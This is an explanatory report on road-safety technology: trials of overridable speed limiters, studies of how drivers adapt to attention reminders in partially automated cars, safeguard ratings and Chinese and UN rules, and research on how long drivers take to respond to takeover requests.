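Lai and colleagues ran two trials around Leeds and two in a mostly rural part of Leicestershire. In each area, they recruited private motorists through newspaper advertisements for one trial and "fleet" drivers, mainly council employees, for the other. The analysis covered 79 people, 44 men and 35 women. Each drove one of the Skodas as an everyday car for about six months, with the limiter off for four weeks, on for 16 and off again for four. Together they drove 570,660 km.

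The cars logged their speed ten times a second. The team reduced this to one record for every 5 m travelled, so that time spent in traffic jams would not dominate the data. They measured overriding as a share of the distance driven while the limiter was available.

| Speed limit | Distance with limiter overridden | Distance over the limit, before | With limiter | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3% | 43% | 42% | 47% |
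| 30 mph | 8.1% | 40% | 35% | 39% |
| 40 mph | 7.7% | 28% | 24% | 28% |
| 50 mph | 7.0% | 28% | 24% | 29% |
| 60 mph | 1.3% | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| 70 mph | 16.3% | 31% | 25% | 33% |

Across all roads, drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance. Nearly half of that was on 70 mph roads, which are mostly motorways and dual carriageways. The figures for 20 mph roads are the least reliable, because only half the participants drove on them and the distances were short. On 60 mph roads, which are mostly rural single carriageways, bends and traffic already kept most drivers below the limit.

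The limiter was more effective than the table suggests. On 30 mph roads, drivers were over the speed limit for 35% of the distance but had overridden the limiter for only 8%. Most of the other speeding was just above the limit, because the system allowed extra throttle so that cars could reach the limit uphill. The limiter's effect is clearer in the 85th percentile speed, which drivers exceeded for only 15% of the distance. Including driving with the limiter overridden, it fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads.

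Men overrode the limiter more than women did (on 30 mph roads, for 9.3% of the distance compared with 6.6%), and younger drivers overrode it more than older ones. People who had said they intended to speed overrode it more than others on 70 mph roads, but not in towns. Fleet drivers overrode it less than private motorists in towns but more on 70 mph roads. Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most needed the limiter tended to use it least, which matches the earlier finding that people who enjoyed speeding used a voluntary system less.

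Overriding also became more frequent as people drove further with the limiter, and Lai and colleagues found no fixed point at which it levelled off. A short trial could therefore underestimate how often drivers override the limiter. The choice of participants could also lead to an underestimate, because the team turned away anyone with a conviction for an offence such as drink-driving or with more than two accidents in three years.

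When the team switched the limiter off, speeding returned to about its original level. Four months of driving at the limit had not created a lasting habit, even though participants reported a weaker intention to speed at the end than at the start. They became less likely to believe speeding would save time, but more likely to believe it would make them feel good.

The trials were far too small to measure crashes, so Lai and colleagues counted sudden hard braking as a rough surrogate safety measure. It happened 19 times in 308,320 km under the limiter's control and 24 times in 242,860 km without it, or about 6 and 10 times per 100,000 km. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no video to show what caused the braking.

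### From lower speeds to fewer crashes

The most widely cited estimates of ISA's benefits come from a 2012 paper by Lai, Carsten and Tate. They estimated that universal use would reduce serious road injuries by up to 29% with a limiter that drivers can't override, 12% with one they can, and 3% with advice alone, according to *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2024).

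Estimates of this kind combine a change in speed with a relationship between speed and crash risk. For example, Özkan, Rowe and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing drivers' intentions to use Intelligent speed Assistance*, cite a World Health Organization estimate that a 1% rise in average speed increases the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. In the Leeds trials, average speed fell by 2.7% on 30 mph roads and 4.6% on 70 mph roads. If the same ratio applies to reductions in speed, fatal crashes would fall by about 11% and 18%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12%, which covers serious injuries, but they are of a similar size. The calculation may understate the benefit, since it uses only average speed and the limiter mainly reduced the highest speeds.

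Any such calculation assumes that slowing a car with a limiter prevents as many crashes as slowing it in other ways, and that drivers don't compensate by following more closely or paying less attention. It also assumes that the public would override the limiter about as often as the people in the trials did. All the Leeds cars had limiters that drivers could override, so only the 12% figure is for a type of system tested in those trials. The 29% and 3% figures require further assumptions about how people would drive with a stricter or weaker system.

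The 29% estimate applies only if drivers cannot override the system, and more than half of the estimated benefit disappears if they can. The figure is often quoted without this condition. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), for example, cites the 2012 paper for the claim that wide adoption of ISA could cut crashes by about 30%.

Overriding the limiter for 9% of the distance could lose drivers so much of the benefit because a limiter only makes a difference when they would otherwise speed. Before they had it, the Leeds drivers were over the limit for roughly 30% of the distance, so the 9% is equivalent to nearly a third of their speeding. It probably also included much of their fastest driving, which carries the most risk.

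The gap between 12% and 3% instead arises because a driver who does nothing stays at about the speed limit with a limiter but above it with a warning. On 30 mph roads, drivers in the trials usually didn't override the limiter, although they had previously driven 40% of the distance over the limit. Much of their speeding in towns was therefore unintended or not worth the effort of pressing a button. The same drivers might not have bothered to slow down for a warning.

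### Limiters in commercial and city fleets

New York City has since tested limiters on a larger scale, in vehicles driven by its employees. According to the *NYC Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024), about 500 vehicles had a device that stopped them from accelerating beyond a set margin over the speed limit, typically 11 mph. In the 270 vehicles analysed, the time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%. Each vehicle had a matched control, according to *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Landsman, 2024), a presentation by one of the city's fleet analysts. For 160 of the 270, the control was the same make, model and year and belonged to the same city agency.

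Matching makes it less likely that a general change in traffic or enforcement caused the drop. But the result covers only speeding by more than 11 mph, so it doesn't show whether drivers who had been going 33 mph on a 25 mph street slowed down. The reduction was larger on fast roads, at 82%, according to ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024).

Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that city employees driving the first 50 cars had deactivated the limiter hundreds of times in four months. Two hundred deactivations would be an average of only one per car per month. The count doesn't show how long each deactivation lasted or whether the driver had a good reason.

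Trials in London had similar results. ETSC reports 62% less speeding in a trial with 360 fleet vehicles. Day and colleagues cite a separate trial on London buses, in which speeding fell from 15–18% to 1–3%, with the clearest improvement around 20 mph zones.

The evidence on crashes is much weaker. For IIHS, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026) gathered the experiences of 13 commercial fleets in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, and those with limiters reported less speeding. One carrier said its preventable collisions had fallen by 30%, according to Claims Journal's *Fleets Saw Sharp Drop in Collisions, Wear After Adopting GPS‑Based Speed Tech* (2026). That figure comes from an interview and has no comparison group. A company may install limiters after an unusually bad year, in which case its crashes would probably have fallen anyway. It may also introduce training or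 closer monitoring at the same time.

Fleet results may not apply to private drivers either. An employer chooses the settings, can see who overrides the limiter and can discipline them for it, whereas a private owner can switch ISA off without consequences. Still, employment alone doesn't make people comply, since fleet drivers in the Leeds trials did not always comply on 70 mph roads.

### Deliberate and unintended speeding

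Psychologists at the University of Sheffield used the theory of planned behaviour to study why private motorists would override a limiter (Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding intentions to override Intelligent Speed Assistance prior to widespread availability*). The theory holds that people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, what they think others would approve of, and how much control they feel they have over it.

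In one study, 121 drivers imagined owning a car with a speed limiter they could override. Attitude, other people's approval and perceived control together explained 61% of the variation in how strongly they intended to override it. Attitude had by far the largest effect (a standardised coefficient of 0.67), other people's approval had a small one (0.16), and perceived control had no clear effect.

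Two groups of beliefs lay behind these attitudes. Some people thought overriding would help them avoid crashes, respond to emergencies and keep control of the car. Others thought it would let them overtake, arrive sooner and enjoy driving fast. Rowe and colleagues recommend addressing the two separately, because telling drivers that speeding saves little time won't persuade those who see overriding as a safety measure.

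Only six of the 121 participants regularly drove a car with any kind of ISA, so the results describe what people expect to do. In the Leeds trials, drivers' intentions explained just 11% of the variation in how much they sped.

The same caution applies to attempts to persuade drivers to use ISA. Özkan and colleagues randomly assigned 1,029 drivers to see either a leaflet and short animation about ISA or similar material about checking engine oil. Those who saw the ISA material said they were more likely to turn the system on, and the difference remained a month later. But none of the drivers had ISA, so the study could not measure whether they would use it. In the Leeds trials, drivers' intentions to speed fell, but their speeding did not.

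In *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*, Day, Norman and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways people speed by accident. A driver may press the pedal too hard (a slip), forget to slow down on entering a lower limit (a lapse), or believe the limit is higher than it is (a mistake). A warning can help with all three but is much less effective against deliberate speeding.

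Day and colleagues interviewed 20 drivers whose cars had a limiter and 20 whose cars didn't. Most people in both groups thought ISA would reduce speeding caused by inattention, and they often saw this as its main benefit. Of the 20 drivers with a limiter, six kept it on all the time, 11 used it for particular journeys and three never used it. Many interviewees said they would use it in variable limits or on unfamiliar roads, where they were most likely to speed by accident. About a quarter defended their own speeding on clear, quiet roads. However, people may prefer to describe their speeding as accidental, and 40 interviews can't show how much of it is.

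### What the law requires

All new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have ISA, but it doesn't have to limit their speed. A draft of the law would have required a limiter that drivers could override, according to Day and colleagues' paper on stakeholders. The final version lets manufacturers choose between a limiter and a warning. Reagan and Cicchino based their survey on systems that EU law allows. The warning they described repeats two or three times and stops after 30 seconds, even if the car is still speeding.

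Manufacturers may prefer speed advice to a limiter. When Day and colleagues interviewed 60 British stakeholders in 2022, five of the six police officers and crash investigators favoured a limiter, compared with three of the 12 people from manufacturing and technology.

National crash totals are unlikely to show whether the EU rule has worked. Suppose cars sold under it account for a tenth of all driving and all only give warnings. If the 3% estimate is right, serious injuries would fall by about 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The usage data that manufacturers must report could show how long drivers leave ISA on, but not whether they slow down.

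In the United States, Virginia and Washington State passed laws in 2025 to put limiters in the cars of some drivers with serious speeding offences, who would be unlikely to choose one themselves. New York also put limiters in 158 city vehicles with a record of risky driving, such as frequent speeding tickets, and ETSC reports that speeding fell sharply in these too. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because vehicles picked for unusually bad records tend to have better ones afterwards.

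Laws that depend on convictions also miss most people who speed often. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, only 26% of frequent speeders had received a speeding ticket in the previous year.

### The case for an override

Wrong speed limits are the most obvious reason to let drivers override a limiter. One owner told Day and colleagues that his car sometimes read the speed limit signs on the backs of lorries and slowed from 70 to 50 mph on the motorway. A driver needs to be able to correct such an error immediately, but it justifies only a brief override. In Rowe and colleagues' study, people who wanted an override for wrong limits also tended to want to drive fast, which suggests they saw an incorrect limit more as a delay than as a danger.

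Overtaking is a stronger safety argument for letting drivers override a limiter. A car that has to gain 50 m on a vehicle travelling at 50 mph needs about 11 seconds and 300 m of road at a steady 60 mph, but less than six seconds and 175 m at 70 mph. Rowe and colleagues cite a simulator study by Jamson, Chorlton and Carsten in which a limiter without an override could make some overtaking worse. They respond that drivers can usually avoid the problem by not overtaking if they would need to speed.

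The Leeds trials suggest that overtaking explains little of the overriding. Risky overtaking happens mainly on single carriageways, where the driver has to use the oncoming lane. Most 60 mph roads are single carriageways, and 60 mph roads accounted for 14% of the distance driven with the limiter available but only 2% of the distance driven with it overridden. Overtaking takes up little distance, so it could account for a larger share of the number of overrides, but it can't explain long stretches of fast driving on motorways.

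The remaining argument is that people won't accept a limiter they can't override. Most of the drivers Day and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to override a limiter and turn it off. The 286 Californian drivers surveyed in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2025) strongly favoured advice or a system they could override. Drivers may object less once they have used a limiter. After the Leeds trials, 56% of participants approved of making everyone use ISA, though people who volunteer for such a trial may be more open to it than others.

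Acceptance matters because a limiter without an override prevents nothing in cars that don't have it. If the 2012 estimates are right, it would do more good than an overridable one as long as it covered at least 41% as much driving. By the same reasoning, an overridable limiter would do more good than a warning. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, 45% of people said they would keep a limiter on and 61% a warning. Multiplying these shares by the estimated reductions of 12% for the limiter and 3% for the warning gives 5.4% and 1.8%. The 12% estimate may already include some drivers who don't use the limiter, and people often misjudge what they will do, but the limiter would still give a larger reduction than the warning if only a fifth of drivers kept it on.

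Designers could also make the override harder to abuse. One driver interviewed by Day and colleagues suggested that it last only 30 seconds or a minute, which is long enough to overtake but not to speed for a whole journey. Another option is to let the car go slightly over the limit before the limiter acts. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, 25% of people found a limiter acceptable if it acted at 1–2 mph over the limit, compared with 54% at 10 mph over. But a 10 mph margin would make the limiter almost useless in towns. Before the Leeds drivers had a limiter, they stayed below 35 mph for 85% of the distance on 30 mph roads, and a limiter set to act at 40 mph would not have changed any of that driving.

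## Attention reminders in partially automated cars

A driver who ignores an attention reminder in a partially automated car may leave nobody watching the road, whereas a driver who overrides a speed limiter is still driving. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records or insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes, so there is no known safety benefit to offset this risk.

### How a car infers attention

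Partially automated cars measure attention indirectly, from the driver's hands, head or eyes. The simplest sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel, so it detects hands only if they move the wheel slightly. A capacitive sensor responds to touch, so it also detects hands resting still. Neither type shows where the driver is looking. A camera can track the eyes or head, but it can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one facing it while daydreaming. It can also give false alarms, for example when a driver takes a long look down a side road before a junction.

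The first reminder is usually mild, because a loud alarm could annoy an attentive driver or startle a distracted one into swerving. Later reminders add sound or vibration to reach drivers who aren't looking at the display. Most cars that slow down as a last resort keep steering to stay in their lane, and some also call for help.

Tesla's Autopilot had four stages in 2021 and 2022:

| Stage | What the car did | How long it lasted |
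|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showed a small grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction, without sound | Up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | Turned the icon red, flashed faster and sounded one short tone | 3 seconds on average, 10 at most |
| 3 | Sounded two short tones | Very briefly |
| 4 | Showed a large red icon, sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip | Until the driver took over |

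The car could also skip stages, and on three occasions it went straight from the first to the last.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how 14 people responded to these reminders in their first month with Autopilot. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. None had used partial automation before. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

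The drivers travelled 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the first stage, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. Four drivers had all the lockouts, and one of them had 12.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
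|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rates are estimates that account for differences between drivers. The rise in first-stage reminders is fairly certain, but escalated reminders were so rare that their true rate could have fallen by anywhere from 23% to 83%.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the reminders escalated. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent on activities such as eating or using a phone was 9 points higher. Drivers also satisfied first-stage reminders faster, which made the reminders about 0.4 seconds shorter. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner than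 in the first week.

The time drivers spent looking at the road may have hardly changed. The share of their time spent looking at things like phones and passengers rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's central screen fell by 8.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road, windows or mirrors 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The silent icon and its instruction were on the central screen, so drivers had to look there to read them.

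### Reminders with a hand on the wheel

Drivers already had a hand on the wheel before about half of the first-stage reminders, so a reminder doesn't prove that the driver was disregarding the car's advice. Where video showed the driver's hands, at least one was also on the wheel before 31 of the 46 escalated reminders and 8 of the 9 lockouts. Some of these drivers may have thought they were already doing what the car required and missed the silent icon. But escalated reminders lasted 18 seconds on average and eventually included a tone, so these drivers were still slow to respond.

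The share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. A rough estimate from these shares and the weekly rates is that first-stage reminders with both hands off the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while those with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. First-stage reminders as a whole rose by 26%.

It also suggests that escalated reminders may have become rarer because drivers learned how much turning force the sensor needed, so fewer reminders escalated while their hands were on the wheel. This would explain why reminders became shorter even though drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put one back in the fourth week as in the first, about 2.8 seconds.

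The study has other limits besides its small sample. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, so experienced owners may behave differently. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention at the time. The researchers examined behaviour only around reminders, not over whole trips, and did not measure the effect on crashes.

### Volvo drivers and owners' opinions

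Another study by IIHS and MIT found more distraction with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The cars received two software updates over three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

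All three groups were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with Pilot Assist on than without it. In the first two groups, this became more common in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on, and this changed little over the month.

Only the third group had the updated attention reminders. Its high figure doesn't prove that the update failed, because the researchers recruited only frequent motorway drivers for that group, and such drivers may have been more inclined to do other things while the car steered.

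*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes a smaller study of 10 drivers of the same model. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were 17 times as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel, and more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention. IIHS corrected both figures after finding errors in how reviewers had coded the video.

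Most owners seem to accept reminders. In IIHS's 2022 survey of owners, the vast majority of those who had received reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying. Just over half of those who had experienced a lockout found it irritating, but after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. A substantial share of ProPILOT owners said they had never received a reminder. They may have been attentive, or the car may have been slow to detect when they weren't.

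### How safeguards differ between cars

IIHS began rating these safeguards in 2024. Mueller and colleagues say the official American guidance on how assistance systems should communicate with drivers was almost a decade out of date at the time. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that none of the first 14 systems tested was rated good. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems were marginal and 11 were poor.

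To meet the criteria for reminders, a car must alert the driver in two ways, such as by sound and light, within ten seconds after the driver looks away or stops being ready to steer. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third type of alert or begin an emergency slowdown. Four systems met these criteria: Teammate, General Motors' Super Cruise and two from Ford. When a test driver looked away with both hands occupied, Teammate gave its first audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems took more than 15 seconds to alert the driver in two ways.

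If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent the driver from using the automation for the rest of the drive. Only Super Cruise did all three. Three systems took no emergency action, including a second system from Lexus, so a manufacturer can have strong safeguards in one system and weak ones in another. Some of these systems may have changed since, because manufacturers can alter reminders with a software update.

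Carmakers disagree about how much a camera helps. Quartz reports that BMW found no clear advantage in its tests from using a driver-facing camera in a system that requires hands on the wheel. BMW does use a camera in its hands-free system, where the wheel can't provide the same information. There is some reason to doubt BMW's view, because drivers in the Autopilot study were looking at the road for most of the time before first-stage reminders, so a camera might have prevented many of those reminders. A camera could also detect a driver who is holding the wheel but looking at a phone, which a wheel sensor can't.

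American carmakers have limited reason to improve their safeguard ratings. According to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car can earn the institute's basic Top Safety Pick award on crash tests, headlights and pedestrian crash prevention alone.

### Rules in Europe and China

UN Regulation No 171 lets manufacturers choose whether to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both. UN delegates have now endorsed hands-free cars for motorways. In these cars, letting go of the wheel can't be treated as inattention, so monitoring the driver's eyes becomes more important.

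China's industry ministry released a more detailed standard in the summer of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have partial automation. The newspaper 新京报 reports in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) that the standard keeps the core of the UN regulation but adds detail on monitoring drivers and informing them about the system.

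The ministry, 工业和信息化部, set out the timings in a consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025). The draft requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes above 10 km/h. The table compares the draft's limits with the IIHS criteria, in seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Latest time for each step | IIHS criteria | Chinese draft, hands off | Chinese draft, eyes off the road |
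|---|---|---|---|
| First reminder | 10 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Sound or vibration | 10 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| Third type of alert, or slowdown | 20 s | 25 s | 13 s |
| Emergency slowdown | 35 s | 25 s | 23 s |

If the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road, the draft allows five more seconds before the first hands-off reminder and delays the later steps accordingly. This may explain why reports of the final standard seem to disagree on how long drivers may let go of the wheel. *脱手五秒就报警* (车德钢, 2026) gives a limit of five seconds, while *智驾新国标明年落地* (陈, 2026) gives ten.

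The draft is stricter about eyes than hands, which makes sense because a driver who is watching the road can notice a hazard and grab the wheel. Even so, a car at 100 km/h travels about 640 m in the 23 seconds before it has to start slowing down. The draft also requires the emergency slowdown only for the most advanced category of system, which can follow a navigation route. Simpler systems only have to continue their final alert for at least ten seconds.

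According to 车德钢, the final standard requires a lockout of at least 30 minutes after one emergency slowdown, or after three escalated reminders within 30 minutes. IIHS's criteria require a lockout only after a driver has let the whole sequence run, but it lasts for the rest of the drive, which is longer on most long trips.

China also requires drivers to complete training before using the automation and to confirm regularly that they have read and understood the instructions, according to 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026). These requirements could help drivers who think the car can drive itself, but the drivers in the Autopilot study had an hour and a half of training and still took their hands off the wheel more over time.

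The effect on Chinese roads won't be clear for years. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that an April 2026 version gave new models 13 months from the start date to comply and already approved models 25 months. If the final standard keeps these periods, new cars of already approved models won't have to comply until early 2029.

### Whether stricter reminders reduce inattention

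Lockouts and escalated reminders became less frequent in the Autopilot study, and the driver with 12 lockouts responded faster to later ones. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowdowns and lockouts deter misuse. But every driver had the same system, so the study can't show whether drivers would have improved as much with a milder system. Most of the evidence on lockouts comes from the driver with 12 lockouts.

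A single lockout doesn't always change a driver's behaviour. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. They may have missed the message or not understood it.

After a lockout, drivers must drive the rest of the trip themselves, whether or not they learn from it, and the Volvo drivers were less distracted without automation. But a lockout may also end the attention reminders, unless the car has a monitor that works independently of the automation, as IIHS notes Subaru's DriverFocus does.

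Earlier reminders could make each lapse of attention shorter without reducing the total time drivers spend looking away. A simplified illustration shows why both matter. Suppose a driver looks away for *L* seconds at a time and can avoid a hazard only by looking up within *m* seconds of its appearance, where *m* is less than *L*. Of the hazards that appear while the driver is looking away, the share noticed too late is

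1 − *m*/*L*

If *m* is two seconds, the driver notices 80% of these hazards too late with ten-second lapses and 60% with five-second lapses. Halving the length of each lapse therefore reduces the danger by a quarter if the driver spends the same total time looking away. If that total rises by a third, the benefit disappears.

In the Autopilot study, reminders became shorter but more frequent, so safety could have improved or worsened. IIHS is similarly concerned that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

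China's lockout rule does little to prevent frequent short lapses, because it counts only escalated reminders. In the Autopilot study, 98% of reminders ended at the first stage and would not have counted. A driver who looks up at every first reminder could repeatedly look away for five seconds without being locked out. At 100 km/h, the car would travel about 140 m during each lapse.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders could start earlier and escalate faster, and that cars could adapt to each driver. For example, a car could base its response on how often it has recently reminded the driver and what the driver did after each reminder. A driver who keeps returning to a phone would then face a stronger response than one who let go of the wheel once. They say this needs further testing. Stricter reminders could produce more false alarms.

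Carmakers could also design the automation to keep drivers more involved in steering. Some systems switch off lane centring when the driver steers, which discourages small corrections. Others allow cooperative steering, in which the driver can adjust the car's position within the lane while the automation stays on. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an online survey of 1,260 owners of both types. Owners of cars with cooperative steering were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to expect to leave their hands off the wheel in tense moments on the road, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

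The survey measured what owners said they would do, and cautious people may choose different cars than less cautious people do. Most drivers believed their car allowed cooperative steering, whether or not it did, so any real difference may come more from how the steering feels than from what drivers know about it.

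## Late responses to requests to take over

The driver of a conditionally automated car may be reading or watching a film when a takeover request comes, and may know nothing about the traffic. A slow response can therefore be a good one if the driver spends the time looking around.

### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the car detects roadworks and sounds an alert. The driver looks up, puts the tablet down, and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They also have to work out where the other vehicles are and whether to brake, steer or carry on. The driver then starts to brake or steer, and needs more time to steady the car's speed and position.

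Researchers usually measure response time up to the driver's first action, often turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake a tenth of the way down. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 papers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer this measure to the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel, because the time people need to get physically ready varies little between situations. Other studies accept simpler actions. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, for example, drivers had eight seconds to take over and could do so by pressing a button. Drivers can do any of these things without understanding the scene.

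Drivers can shorten their takeover time by looking less before they act, but this may cause a crash, for example if they swerve around a stopped car without checking the next lane. According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Sanghavi and colleagues found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another simulator study, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and neither poor visibility nor a shorter gap to the car ahead changed this significantly. The risk of a collision depended on what the drivers did after reacting and how long they took to do it.

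### Average takeover times

The standard baseline for takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

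The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound instead of only a visual one* | −1.41 s |

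*Five or fewer studies.

Across all the studies, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers don't always respond as fast as they can. When they have time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. The team therefore advises designers to give drivers enough time instead of aiming for the shortest response.

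The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for car owners. More than half of the 520 averages came from urgent situations or from participants told to react as fast as possible. In most of the studies, participants also went through several conditions, so many had practised. An owner who gets a first request after weeks of smooth driving has had no such practice.

### The slowest drivers

The drivers slowest to take over are the most likely to crash, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long they take. Takeover times are usually skewed, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers with no urgent hazard took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

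Average takeover times leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the reported averages too low. They also warn that crashes may come from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't show how much time is safe.

Ten seconds can be long enough for the average driver to take over but too short for some. As an invented example, suppose that 100 drivers receive a request to take over and that "ready" means they understand the scene well enough to drive.

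| Drivers | Time until ready | Ready within 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 s | Yes |
| 20 | 7 s | Yes |
| 8 | 13 s | No |
| 2 | Never | No |

The 98 drivers who respond are ready after 5.3 seconds on average, about half the time allowed, but 10 of the 100 drivers are not ready in time. If a better alert made the fastest 70 drivers one second quicker, the average would fall to 4.6 seconds, but the same 10 would still not be ready in time. Allowing 15 seconds would be enough for eight of them. The other two never respond, so more time would not help them.

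Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when they have far more, partly because they may take an early request for a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. A car could plausibly allow more time for a driver who is holding a phone. Predicting which rare driver will need 25 seconds would be harder, and the car can give extra time only if it detects the need for a takeover early enough.

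### Sleeping drivers

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied people who woke to a takeover request. The 24 participants, who had slept about four hours the night before, had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a driving simulator with the seat reclined. The car then raised the seat, sounded a tone and gave them 30 seconds to take over by pressing a button. For comparison, each participant also stayed awake for a drive while listening to a podcast.

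Participants made more driving errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than after staying awake, although their takeover times were not significantly longer. This shows that takeover time can miss a serious loss of driving ability. The clearest delay came after the lightest stage of sleep, but the sample was too small to prove that people respond more slowly after light sleep than after deep sleep. After deeper sleep, participants' heart rates rose while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, which the team suggests may reflect the stress of having to act.

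These takeovers were easier than many real ones would be, because participants knew that a request might come, had practised a takeover before each session and took control on a straight, empty road. Thirty seconds may also be far too short to recover fully. Tomzig and colleagues cite aviation guidelines that recommend pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

### Evidence from real cars

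Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car, and *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, a later study on public roads, still describes the evidence as coming mainly from simulators. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which drivers took an average of only 1.14 seconds to respond. The manufacturers' reports may cover test drivers who were watching for trouble, so this average doesn't show that ordinary owners respond faster on the road than in a simulator.

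A driver may also respond late because the car gave the alert too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their steering could not handle. The cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have done so more than two seconds after the car left the lane, and someone reading the log would see a slow response rather than a late alert.

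### What the car does if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for conditional automation on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does nothing, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop in the safest place it can reach.

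| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual alert, add sound or vibration, stop any film or game on its own screens, and keep driving |
| Within 4 s | Strengthen the alert and include a warning the driver can feel |
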